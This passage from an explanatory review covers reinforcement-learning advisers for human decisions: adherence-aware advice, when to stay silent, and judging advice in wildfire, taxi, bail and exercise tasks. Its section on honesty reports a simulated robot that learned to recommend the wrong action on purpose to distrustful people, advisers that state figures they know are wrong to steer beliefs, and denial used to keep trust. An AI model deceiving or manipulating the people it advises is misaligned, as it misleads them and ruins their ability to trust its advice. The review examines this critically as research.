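There are infinitely many values between 0 and 1, but neighbouring ones should give similar results. To make sure of this, the researchers add a small random boost to the value of every action except the best, so that an action just outside the margin sometimes gets in. The average result then changes smoothly with ε, and a game played at 0.10 also tells them something about 0.11. Their algorithm exploits this by zooming in:

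1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play several games at the midpoint of each.
2. Discard any interval whose average result falls too far below the best one.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games per interval and a stricter cut-off.

In the version the researchers tested, each interval gets 4 games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third, so most games go to margins that already look promising.

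### The wildfire game

The researchers tested the system on 1,600 people, who each played ten games in which they fought a simulated forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to healthy tiles next to those still burning, more easily where the trees are dense. A tile that the player doesn't put out burns for three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. An RL agent had learned to play from 150,000 simulated games, and the system used the agent's Q-values to fade out the less promising tiles, which players could not select.

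The best results came with margins between 0.08 and 0.12. People using the system earned a reward 29.65% higher than people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the agent playing alone. The reward is the negative of the number of tiles lost to the fire, so the first figure means that roughly 30% less forest burned, not that 30% more was saved.

Beating the agent is the more surprising result, because the agent was much better than unaided players. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the result worse. The kitchen game couldn't have produced complementarity, since nobody can improve on the optimal policy. In the wildfire game the agent was imperfect, and players evidently corrected some of its mistakes by choosing well among its top options.

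The size of this advantage is less certain than the improvement over unaided people. The researchers used the same games to identify the best margin and to measure the advantage at that margin, and choosing the highest of many results tends to overstate the effect. However, luck is unlikely to account for all of the advantage, because the difference was statistically significant and people also outperformed the agent at several other margins.

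The researchers ran the bandit algorithm on the study's results after participants had played 400 games at each of a fixed series of margins. It found the best margin with fewer games than a method that tried all margins equally. But one of the searches had a budget of 30,000 games, and participants had played only 16,000, so it must have reused some results. An organisation tuning the system for its own staff might struggle to collect that much data, particularly if each "game" was a course of medical treatment.

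### The freedom to refuse

One objection is that the wildfire players did better because the system prevented them from making worse choices. A kitchen player could ignore the tip, but a wildfire player couldn't put out a faded tile. With a margin of 0, the player would have had only one tile to click, so the agent would in effect have been playing the game. On this view, the system is closer to automation than to advice, and the improvement over unaided people shows mainly that the agent was better at the game than they were.

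The researchers restrict the choice on purpose, because people often struggle to tell when to follow ordinary advice. With a reduced set, people don't have to judge this and only choose among options that the agent already rates highly. A margin of 1 lets people choose freely, and a margin of 0 leaves the decision to the agent, apart from the small random boost. The best margin should therefore do at least as well, on average, as the better of these two settings.

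The objection can't explain the whole result, since a system that only imposed the agent's choices would have matched the agent's performance, and these players beat it. But the safeguard covers only average performance. Suppose the driver hears on the radio that the train has been cancelled, but the adviser lacks this information and still offers the station as the only option. The driver would have to go there instead of staying at the hotel, as a driver who was free to refuse would. The researchers argue for such systems partly because people have information the agent lacks, such as what a patient has told a doctor, but a narrow margin can prevent people from using that information. The system also applies the same margin in every state, although the researchers expect that varying it could improve results. They say that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety and fairness.

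An adviser could show people the same reduced set of options but let them choose outside it. The wildfire study did not test this, so its results don't reveal how much of the gain came from pointing out the good options and how much from blocking the others.

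## Why is the best decision not always the best advice?

The algorithm that chose tips for the kitchen game scored each one as if everyone would follow it. An adviser that always recommends the action with the highest Q-value likewise assumes the person will follow its advice at every later step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, drop this assumption and work out what an adviser should recommend to someone who will follow only some of its advice.

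They treat the person's behaviour as a mixture of the advice and the person's habit:

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

Here π_alg is the policy the adviser recommends, π_base is what the person does without advice, and π_eff is the policy the person actually carries out. Adherence, θ, is the probability that the person follows the advice at any one decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization estimate that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%.

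Suppose a taxi driver habitually waits outside the hotel, which pays 5 points. The adviser has found a better plan with two steps. The driver should go to the ferry terminal and then, when the boat docks, move round to the side exit where the foot passengers come out. The whole plan pays 10. A driver who goes to the terminal but waits at the main entrance, as he would at any other building, gets nothing. (The numbers are again invented.)

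The driver completes the plan only if he follows both pieces of advice, which has probability θ². With probability 1 − θ he ignores the first piece and stays at the hotel. Recommending the plan therefore earns, on average,

10θ² + 5(1 − θ)

Recommending the hotel earns 5 at any level of adherence, because the driver would wait there anyway.

| Adherence (θ) | Recommending the ferry plan | Recommending the hotel |
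|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

The plan is the better advice only when θ exceeds 0.5. When θ is 0.4, the driver would be better off with no adviser. He completes the plan 16% of the time and stays at the hotel 60% of the time. In the remaining 24%, he drives to the terminal, falls back on his habit and earns nothing. The kitchen players who did worse with the correct tip "sous-chef should plate twice" may also have started on the better plan and then fallen back on their habits.

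### Advice for someone who may ignore it

The taxi driver can lose at most 5 points by following half a plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct a case in which the loss has no limit. The optimal plan takes the person through an unfamiliar state to collect a single extra reward of 0.1. In that state, the person habitually takes an action that leads into a trap, where every later step brings a loss. Without advice, this habit did no harm because the person never reached that state. In medicine, the unfamiliar state could be a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

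The loss from the trap can be arbitrarily large if the discount factor is close enough to 1, even if the person departs from the advice very rarely. Even with a discount factor of 0.5, the plan does worse than the habit unless adherence is above 0.95.

This example was constructed as a worst case. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also simulated two ordinary tasks, deciding when to repair an ageing machine and choosing a drug dose for a patient whose health changes over time. They compared the plan that is optimal if people always follow it with advice adjusted for how often people actually follow it.

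| Task | Person's habit | Adherence from which the unadjusted plan is the best advice | Largest loss from not adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Drug dose | Always low | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Drug dose | Always medium | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Drug dose | Always high | 0.20 | Close to 0 |

The dose a doctor habitually falls back on matters as much as how often the doctor follows the advice. The unadjusted plan gives a low dose to the two healthiest groups of patients and a high dose to everyone else. Sometimes falling back on a high dose does little damage to this plan, but falling back on a low dose leaves very sick patients undertreated.

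Finding the adjusted advice takes only a small change to Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [θ · Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · Q(s, habit)]

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s when the person adheres with probability θ. Q(s, a) is the reward for a move plus the discounted V of the state it leads to. The second term of V(s) is the same whatever the adviser recommends, so the adviser still picks the action with the highest Q-value. But the Q-values have changed, because they now account for the chance that the person will ignore later advice. Being at the ferry terminal is worth 10θ instead of 10. When θ is 0.4, that is 4, which is less than the hotel's 5.

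The equation describes an ordinary decision problem in which the person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise acts out of habit, so standard methods can solve it. The adviser gains nothing by choosing its recommendation at random, because an average over several recommendations can't beat the best of them. It can also give the same advice each time the person returns to the same state, because the person's habit and adherence haven't changed.

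If the numbers of states and actions are finite, there are only finitely many such fixed policies, so the best advice changes in steps as adherence rises. In the taxi example, it changes at 0.5. The unadjusted plan always remains the best advice over some range just below perfect adherence.

If the adviser knows the adherence and the habit, adjusted advice never does worse on average than the habit alone, because the adviser can always recommend the habit. Higher adherence also never makes the average result of adjusted advice worse. Unadjusted advice has neither property, and in the taxi example, raising adherence to it from 0 to 0.25 makes the results worse.

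The adjustment matters only when one decision affects the next. If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients and each treatment has an immediate result, low adherence to the advice reduces its benefit but does not change which advice is best. Experiments that ask people for separate judgements therefore can't reveal the problem.

### An adviser that can stay silent

In this model, recommending the person's habitual action has the same effect as saying nothing. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds silence as a separate action, called "defer", and lets adherence depend on both the state and the recommended action. A person who rejects the advice chooses among the other actions in the same relative proportions as usual.

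Under this rule, even correct advice can make the right action less likely. Suppose a driver goes to the station on 60% of evenings without being told, but when advised to go there, he accepts the advice only half the time. Recommending the station lowers his chance of going there from 60% to 50%, so the adviser should say nothing.

Constant advice can also annoy people, so Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty, β, from the adviser's reward each time it gives advice. At an adherence of 0.8, the ferry plan earns 2.4 points more than the hotel. It takes an average of 1.8 pieces of advice, because the driver always needs the first piece and needs a second if he reaches the terminal, which happens 80% of the time. The plan is worth recommending if β is less than about 1.33 points.

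Chen and colleagues prove that their adviser speaks only when speaking now and advising optimally afterwards is worth at least β more than staying silent to the end. Raising β therefore restricts advice to the moments where most is at stake. People who can't quantify how much the advice annoys them can set a limit instead, such as an average of three pieces of advice per game.

An adviser rarely knows in advance how often a person will follow it. Chen and colleagues give one algorithm for an adviser that knows the task and the person's habits but not the adherence:

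1. Assume at first that the person will follow every piece of advice.
2. Work out the best advice under the current assumption and give it for one game.
3. Record which advice the person followed, and lower the assumed adherence to the highest level that fits the records.
4. Repeat.

The optimism makes the adviser try advice that might be valuable. If the person ignores it, its estimated value falls and the adviser tries different advice. With high probability, the advice is more than ε worse than the best in at most on the order of H²S²A/ε² games, where H is the number of steps in a game, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound for a comparable general-purpose RL algorithm is H times as large.

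Their second algorithm starts without knowing the task, the person's habits or the person's adherence to advice. It explores first, then computes near-optimal advice for every value of β at once, so that people can choose how often the adviser gives advice. It needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² games.

These guarantees are of little use to an adviser with one human client. Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a version of the video game *Flappy Bird* with about 20 steps, 140 states and three moves. For ε = 1, which corresponds to one star collected, the first expression already comes to more than 23 million games. Learning can be much faster than this worst-case limit, and the first algorithm lost less reward while learning than a leading general-purpose one.

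The players in these tests were simulated too. One chased stars and the other avoided walls. Both followed advice 90% of the time, or 70% when the advice was to climb steeply. With β at 0.3, the adviser mostly gave no advice to the star-chaser where there were few walls, or to the wall-avoider where there were few stars. The tests show that the algorithms work on players who behave as the model assumes, but not whether people behave that way.

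### Adherence that changes

The taxi calculation treats the driver's two decisions as independent. Suppose instead that 40% of drivers follow every piece of advice and the rest follow none. Average adherence is still 0.4, but no driver follows only part of the plan. Recommending the ferry plan then earns 10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 7 points on average, compared with 5 for the hotel. An adviser given only the average adherence would wrongly recommend the hotel. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their model covers random adherence when it is independent from one step to the next, but they leave open whether it also covers randomness that persists over time.

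Other departures from a constant θ are easier to handle. Adherence can vary by state, as when a doctor is warier of the adviser with critically ill patients, or by action, as when a doctor accepts a dose close to the usual one more readily than a very different one. Both versions still reduce to ordinary decision problems. If the adviser knows only that adherence lies within some range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guarantee. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows any probabilistic response to a recommendation, so a driver told to accelerate may accelerate less than advised instead of obeying or refusing.

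Planning is harder when the advice changes how likely people are to follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave this case open. They conjecture that planning for advice and adherence that affect each other would be intractable in tasks as complex as theirs, and warn that any rule for how adherence changes could be wrong.

Other researchers have proposed different rules for how advice affects later adherence. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) assumes that unnecessary advice reduces it. In the paper's main simulations, each correct but redundant recommendation cuts adherence by 30%, so three in a row take it from 1 to 0.34. Adherence recovers when advice prevents a mistake, or when the person makes one after ignoring the advice. By contrast, in one model from *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), judges become more responsive to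 an algorithm's recommendations the more often they see them. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) assumes that following advice is tiring, so a patient who completes a demanding treatment today is less likely to follow the next recommendation.

Steyvers and Mayer's adviser can't observe adherence directly, so it infers it from the person's right and wrong decisions. In a simulated run that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar situations, the person was right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. When the situation changed at random, well-timed advice had a smaller advantage over constant advice, 86.6% against 83.6%. All this advice was correct, so the model doesn't account for the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues observed after people saw an algorithm make mistakes.

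Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) account for the adviser's mistakes in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. In their model, the probability that a person follows a robot's advice equals the person's trust in it, and one failure counts as much as two successes. If trust starts at 0.67, one failure lowers it to 0.59, and with their settings it takes four successes to restore it.

Studies of people support the general idea that adherence to advice changes, but do not settle how. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the choices of people who could send a delivery robot out on its own or steer it themselves. People were more likely to let it go alone when their trust was high. After a failure, a long explanation repaired trust most effectively. However, in a pension-choice experiment with 400 participants,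 *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that adding a rationale made no statistically distinguishable difference to how closely people followed the recommendation.

Adjusting the advice has had some success outside simulations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where changing the recommended box size when packers seemed likely to override it reduced packing time by 4.5%. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants in which an adviser shifted its recommendations to offset the errors of a second AI source. The shift lowered the average error of people's final forecasts but did not eliminate it. Neither study directly tests the sequential model. A direct test would have to compare adjusted and unadjusted plans in a task where people can get stuck halfway.

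### Is adjusted advice honest?

At an adherence of 0.4, the adjusted adviser tells the driver to wait at the hotel, even though it calculates that the ferry plan would pay twice as much if he followed it through. If he takes the recommendation to mean that nothing better is available, he is mistaken.

The recommendation can also be read as a claim about what this driver should do, given how he usually behaves. Read that way, it is correct, because setting off for the terminal is worth 4 points to him and staying is worth 5. A doctor reasons the same way when prescribing a slightly weaker pill to be taken once a day because the patient would forget a stronger one taken three times a day, and few patients would call that a lie.

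This defence depends on the adviser being right about the driver. If he would have followed both steps, the advice loses him 5 points and he has no way of noticing. The adviser may not detect the error either. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when the recommendation matches the habit, nobody can tell from the person's action whether they followed the advice. An adviser that underestimates a driver and keeps recommending the hotel therefore collects no evidence that would correct its estimate.

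The forecasts that Liu and Sinchaisri study are harder to defend, because the adviser gives a number it has calculated to be wrong, even when it wants the person to reach the right one. Suppose a driver expects 20 passengers at the station, the adviser expects 30, and the driver always settles halfway between his own number and the one he is told. To bring him to 30, the adviser has to say 40. In their model, the optimal recommendation corrects for the person's prior belief in this way, and also counters whatever a personal AI assistant is likely to say. The target can be the truth or "an institutional or strategic objective", and the mathematics is the same for both.

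Guo and colleagues found a more extreme case. Their simulated robot advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering each of a series of buildings. When its model of human behaviour assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends, the robot learned to deliberately recommend the wrong action to them and to lower their trust further. It did not do this when the model assumed that they ignore the robot and use their own judgement. The manipulation resulted from the first assumption combined with a reward that counted only the outcome of the mission.

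Guo and colleagues reduced the manipulation by rewarding the robot for recommendations that proved right, which in their model are the ones that build trust. The correction weakened towards the end of the mission, when the robot had little left to gain from trust. It also lowered the mission score when trust was low from the start and people actually did the opposite of what the robot recommended. Rewarding trust itself would be less reliable, because Mangalindan and colleagues found that denial was the most effective way for a robot to avoid losing trust after a failure.

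One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the advice would still work if the person knew how the adviser had arrived at it. A driver who knows he seldom finishes a plan has the same reason to stay at the hotel after learning that the adviser took this into account. But a driver who learns that the adviser recommends 40 to get him to choose 30 will correct for the exaggeration, and one who does the opposite of what he hears will stop once he knows that the robot's advice depends on it. Liu and Sinchaisri's model excludes this reaction by assuming that people treat the recommendation as an honest but imprecise estimate.

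For the ferry plan, the adviser could avoid the problem by stating the condition: "The terminal pays more, but only if you move to the side exit when the boat docks. Otherwise, stay at the hotel." This is true at every level of adherence, and it lets the driver estimate what he will do. He might also be more likely to take the second step, because he would know about it before setting off. But a plan for a 54-step shift would need far more conditions than a driver could keep in mind.

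## When should an adviser help, and how much?

An adviser that can stay silent needs a way to tell when its advice would help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a system to predict this from decisions other people had made without advice.

Their setting was the American courts, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Many judges see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Noti and Chen used an existing algorithm of this kind and asked online participants, not judges, to estimate the risk for real defendants from past cases. All these defendants had been released before trial, so the researchers knew whether each one was arrested again or failed to appear.

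In an earlier experiment, people gave their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and could then revise. The data suggested that the algorithm's estimate was often unnecessary, because people's first estimate was at least as accurate in 66% of cases. It was more accurate in 36%, and in about a third of those cases, people made it worse after seeing the algorithm's.

The training had three steps:

1. Collect 6,250 risk estimates that 250 people made without advice.
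2. Compare each one with the algorithm's estimate and with what the defendant did. Label the case "advise" if the algorithm came closer and "stay silent" if it didn't. A third of the cases got the label "advise".
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate.

The classifier treats each case separately and ignores how advice now might affect later decisions, so it is not reinforcement learning. But it has an advantage over an adviser that uses only the case, because it also uses the person's own estimate. For example, it can learn to offer advice when someone gives a high risk estimate for a kind of defendant whose risk people usually overestimate.

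In the main experiment, 1,096 new participants each judged 50 defendants. They always gave their own estimate first, and the five groups differed in when they then saw the algorithm's estimate.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Participants | Correct choices between advice and silence | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
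| Always | 220 | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| At random, about 30% of the time | 200 | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| When the trained policy chose to advise | 218 | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Only when it was closer to the truth than theirs | 200 | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

Both scores depend on the error, the distance between the final estimate and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the error squared. An estimate of 30% for a defendant who kept the terms has an error of 0.3, so its linear score is 0.7 and its quadratic score is 0.91.

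People made significantly better predictions with the trained policy than with constant advice. Advising at random brought no such gain, so the benefit came from the timing and not merely from giving less advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80 on the two measures. People using the trained policy scored slightly higher on one and slightly lower on the other, and Noti and Chen call their performance comparable to the algorithm's.

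The policy still made many mistakes. It advised in 37% of cases, and in about a third of those the person's own estimate was at least as good as the algorithm's. It also missed about a third of the cases in which advice would have helped. The last group in the table didn't have these problems because its policy looked up what the defendant later did.

Better timing also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", participants with the trained policy wrongly gave that rating to 23% of the defendants who kept the terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%. A court that worries most about missing such defendants might prefer constant advice. False alarms became rarer for both black and white defendants but remained far more common for black defendants (32% against 13%).

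### Rare advice and frequent advice

People who saw the algorithm's estimate every time gave it an average weight of 0.32. In the three groups that saw it only some of the time, the weight was between 0.77 and 0.81.

Part of that gap may come from how the program presented the advice. The trained policy's message warned participants that their estimate was likely to have a high error, while participants with constant advice saw only the algorithm's figure. The warning can't explain the whole gap, because people who received advice at random got no warning and still gave the advice a weight of 0.77.

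Noti and Chen therefore looked within the random group, where some people happened to receive more advice than others. Those who received advice more often gave it less weight (correlation −0.29). Noti and Chen call this a *scarcity effect* and suggest that people either get used to frequent advice and stop paying attention, or value rare advice more.

The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation between participants. The amount of advice people got was also not entirely random. The program skipped the advice whenever a participant's estimate already matched the algorithm's, so people who tended to agree with the algorithm got advice less often, and they may also have been more willing to follow it.

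Constant advice affected people's judgement of a case even before they saw the advice for it. The algorithm never gave a defendant a risk of zero. Participants without advice estimated zero 10.5% of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates overall. With constant advice, the share fell to about 2% because people learned to imitate the algorithm. With the trained policy it stayed at 11%, so these participants kept a strength that the algorithm lacked.

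### Choosing a form of help

Noti and Chen's policy either shows a number or shows nothing. The policy that Buçinca and colleagues trained for the exercise task has more options. One question in that task is about Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who is obese, takes little exercise and wants to become more flexible and lose weight. The policy can give the participant no help, or it can show an explanation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", without revealing which set of exercises the AI recommends. It can also show the recommendation with the explanation, or put both behind a button. Having to click is a mild form of "cognitive forcing", which means getting people to think before they see an answer.

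When the AI suggested the worse set, its explanation was true but irrelevant to the person's goal. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, the explanation might be that running makes the most of the intensity they can manage.

The policy chooses on the basis of a state with five parts.

| Part of the state | Possible values |
|---|---|
| The participant's need for cognition | Low, high |
| What makes one set better on this question | Intensity, goal, safety, medical condition |
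| The AI's suggestion on this question | Right, wrong |
| The participant's record so far on questions of this kind | Weak, strong (the line is at 60% correct) |
| The participant's score on three opening questions | Low, high |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states.

Need for cognition is how motivated a person is to think hard, rather than how able they are to do so. The researchers measured it because earlier studies had found that people with a high need for cognition gained more from explanations without recommendations. They used four questions from an established 18-item questionnaire and split people into two groups at the median. People with a low need for cognition might need a different kind of help to learn anything.

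To get training data, the researchers had 142 people answer 24 questions each with forms of help chosen largely at random, plus nine test questions without help. They then used Q-learning, an RL method that goes through recorded decisions one at a time and adjusts the value of the action taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the difference between a new estimate of the action's value, based on the record, and its current value. The learning rate, α, sets how much of that difference each update closes. After 200 passes through the data, the policy picks the form of help with the highest Q-value in each state. Learning from records, known as *offline* RL, avoids trying out unhelpful forms of assistance on people while the policy is still learning.

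The researchers trained three policies by varying the discount factor, γ, and λ, the weight that the reward gives to later answers without help:

| Policy | λ | γ | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | Right answers on the current question |
| Learning | 1 | 0.99 | Right answers later, without help |
| Combined | 0.5 | 0 | Both, with equal weight |

Setting γ to 0 removes future Q-values from the equation, so the accuracy policy doesn't plan ahead. The Q-value of an explanation, for example, estimates how often people in that state answered correctly after seeing one. The combined policy doesn't plan ahead either, but its reward includes later test answers. Because the records were complete, the researchers could credit each piece of help with the participant's later answer on the same concept.

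The study had little data for this purpose. Its 142 participants made 3,408 decisions in the parts where help was available. That is about 13 for each combination of the 64 states and four forms of help, and about 7 where the AI was wrong.

The accuracy policy still learned a sensible pattern. When the AI was right, the policy mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation, or sometimes the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the policy usually gave no help. For people with a low need for cognition, it also chose help on request in these cases. Those participants had requested help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering them help on request was nearly the same as giving none.

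The learning policy gave people with a low need for cognition more explanations without recommendations, and more help on request, than it gave others. The policy's choices did not visibly depend on whether the AI was right, perhaps because even the explanations for wrong suggestions taught people something true about exercise.

### Better answers, but little learning

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in two experiments. Participants answered questions without help, then with help, then without help again. Both experiments compared the policies with an AI that showed a recommendation and an explanation on every question, labeled "constant recommendations" in the table.

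| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Answers with help: accuracy policy against constant recommendations | Better for both groups | Better for both groups |
| Where people with the accuracy policy beat the AI | High need for cognition: 75% | Low need for cognition: 77% |
| Later answers without help: learning policy against constant recommendations | No significant difference | No significant difference |
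| Later answers without help: learning policy against accuracy policy | Better for low need for cognition only | No significant difference |

In the second experiment, the accuracy policy also produced more right answers than either constant explanations or a random mixture of the four forms of help. Choosing the help to suit the situation therefore improved immediate accuracy in both experiments.

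Complementarity was less consistent. The paper reports it for one group in each experiment, and the groups were different. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time without help and 75% with the accuracy policy, which was also better than the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition beat the AI. Harvard's engineering school says in its announcement of the journal publication that the policies achieved complementarity "in many cases", which makes it sound more common than these results show.

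The results for learning were weaker still. The learning policy beat only the accuracy policy, and only in one experiment. Even there, people with a low need for cognition learned no more from the learning policy than from constant recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice, because it had 15 questions with help instead of 21. They also point out that the explanations taught facts about exercises but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences, which the task required.

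Planning for later rewards sets RL apart from simpler methods, but the policy that worked best here did not take later rewards into account. The combined policy roughly matched the accuracy policy on immediate answers and the learning policy on later ones. Since the policies produced no significant differences in learning in that experiment, this does not show that one policy can improve both immediate accuracy and learning.

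The second experiment also complicated the common explanation that people follow wrong advice because they don't think about it. People with a low need for cognition learned more from constant explanations than from constant recommendations with explanations, which suggests that they were thinking harder. They also followed the AI more often when it was wrong, perhaps because people can find a true but irrelevant remark persuasive even when they think about it carefully.

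People also could not easily tell which kind of help had taught them something. In the second experiment, participants with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more from the accuracy and combined policies than from constant recommendations, but their test scores did not differ significantly.

### An adviser that knows when it is wrong

The accuracy policy could stay silent at the right moments because the researchers gave it information on whether the AI's suggestion was correct. They did this to keep other factors from affecting the results. Harvard SEAS describes this input as the AI model's confidence, but confidence is much weaker information because a model can be confident and wrong.

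The information was especially powerful in this task because participants chose between only two sets of exercises. If the AI's suggestion was wrong, the other set had to be right. The whole system therefore had enough information to choose correctly every time, even though the AI's accuracy was 71% or 73%.

None of the fixed or random forms of help used this information, so the experiments can't separate its effect from the effect of adapting to each person. A useful comparison would have been a simple rule that shows the recommendation when it is right and nothing when it is wrong. It would have behaved much like the accuracy policy, which treated the two groups almost alike. The rule might have produced most of the gain without RL.

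A calculation with invented numbers shows what would change if the adviser had to rely on its own confidence. Suppose the adviser is 90% likely to be right on half of the questions and 50% likely on the rest, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A beginner is right 60% of the time alone, 90% after a right recommendation and 30% after a wrong one. A more experienced person is right 80%, 90% and 50% of the time in the same three situations.

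| Right answers out of 100 | Beginner | Experienced person |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60 | 80 |
| Constant advice | 72 | 78 |
| Silent whenever the AI is wrong | 81 | 87 |
| Silent whenever the AI is unsure | 72 | 83 |

Knowing when the AI is wrong gains nine points over constant advice for both people. Knowing only when it is unsure gains five points for the experienced person and none for the beginner. Advice pays when

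c · G > (1 − c) · L

where c is the probability that the recommendation is right, G is how much a right recommendation raises the person's chance of answering correctly, and L is how much a wrong one lowers it. For the beginner, G and L are both 30 percentage points, so advice pays whenever c is above 50%. With two options, c should never fall below 50% if the AI's confidence is accurate, because the AI would then recommend the other option. Silence therefore gains the beginner nothing. The experienced person has only 10 points to gain and 30 to lose, so the adviser should speak only when c is above 75%.

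With a real uncertainty estimate, a good policy would therefore depend much more on the person's skill. It would also make mistakes that the accuracy policy avoided, such as withholding correct recommendations from people who needed them.

Noti and Chen's results suggest how large the loss might be, although their task was different. Their trained policy had no information about when the algorithm was closer to the truth. It achieved about three-fifths of the perfect policy's advantage over constant advice on the linear score, but only a fifth on the quadratic score. By that measure, real uncertainty could remove about two-fifths to four-fifths of the benefit of good timing.

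### Withholding correct advice

The policies described so far withhold advice mainly to protect people from bad advice. Steyvers and Mayer ask when an adviser that is always right should still stay silent. In one of their examples, a car warns its driver of a possible collision every time they pull into their own garage. The driver has parked there many times, and after enough warnings may stop paying attention to any of the car's warnings.

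In Steyvers and Mayer's model, a situation is either familiar or unfamiliar. With the default settings, a person without help is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. They treat adherence, θ, as a measure of the person's attention to the adviser. It falls to (1 − η)θ after unnecessary advice and rises to θ + η(1 − θ) when advice prevents a mistake or the person makes one. It stays the same when the adviser is silent and the person decides correctly.

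Suppose a driver starts with full attention and gets five unnecessary warnings in the garage. With the default η of 0.3, attention falls to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the driver then has to park somewhere unfamiliar, the probability of parking correctly with advice is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 42%. If the car had given no warnings in the garage, where the driver didn't need help, the driver would have followed the later advice and parked correctly.

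The model therefore doesn't need the fixed penalty per piece of advice that Chen and colleagues used to make an adviser "defer". Unnecessary advice is already penalized through the mistakes the person makes after they stop listening.

Because the adviser can't see how much attention the person is paying, its task is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The adviser assigns a probability to each of 20 possible levels of attention and updates these probabilities after every decision. It then simulates several steps ahead, with and without advice, and chooses whichever should lead to more correct decisions.

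Steyvers and Mayer changed one setting at a time to see when this planning helps. The figures are the percentage of decisions the simulated person got right.

| Setting | Well-timed advice | Constant advice |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Attention changes more slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| Person is right 90% of the time in familiar situations | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Person is right 80% of the time in familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% |
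| Person is right 70% of the time in unfamiliar situations | 89.4% | 88.9% |

Planning helps most when the person's attention recovers slowly. It doesn't help when the person is right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because the best policy is then to advise every time. If the adviser stayed silent, the person would have a one-in-five chance of making a mistake, and that risk outweighs the benefit of more attention later. Holding back correct advice makes sense only if the adviser is nearly certain that the person can manage alone.

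All these results come from simulations in which the person follows the same rules that the adviser uses for planning. The rules assume that people can tell whether they would have been right without the advice. Real people may not be able to, and someone who wrongly thinks "I'd have done that anyway" would lose interest in an adviser that had just prevented a mistake.

The scarcity effect that Noti and Chen found fits the idea that frequent advice loses its influence but doesn't confirm this model, in which only unnecessary advice reduces attention. In the model, frequent advice does no harm if it keeps preventing mistakes. Noti and Chen measured how often people received advice but not how often they needed it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same amount of advice and varying how much of it was unnecessary.

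## How can a reinforcement learning agent justify its advice?

A person who receives a recommendation may want to know the reason for it. An adviser predicting whether a defendant will return to court can point to facts about the case, such as the defendant's record. But the reason for driving to the station is something that hasn't happened yet. Nobody is waiting there now, and the trip is worthwhile only if the train arrives and the driver keeps going long enough to meet it. The advice therefore depends partly on what the adviser will recommend later and how the driver responds.

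The station's Q-value of 16 points comes from two fares and four empty steps. These could occur in 15 different orders during the hour, all with the same total, so the Q-value doesn't show which order the agent has learned to expect.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that Q-values don't always contain enough information to work out afterwards what future the agent expected. In their example, an agent moves up or down and can then collect a reward of 2 on either route. The starting position is worth 2 in both cases, so its value doesn't show which route the agent takes.

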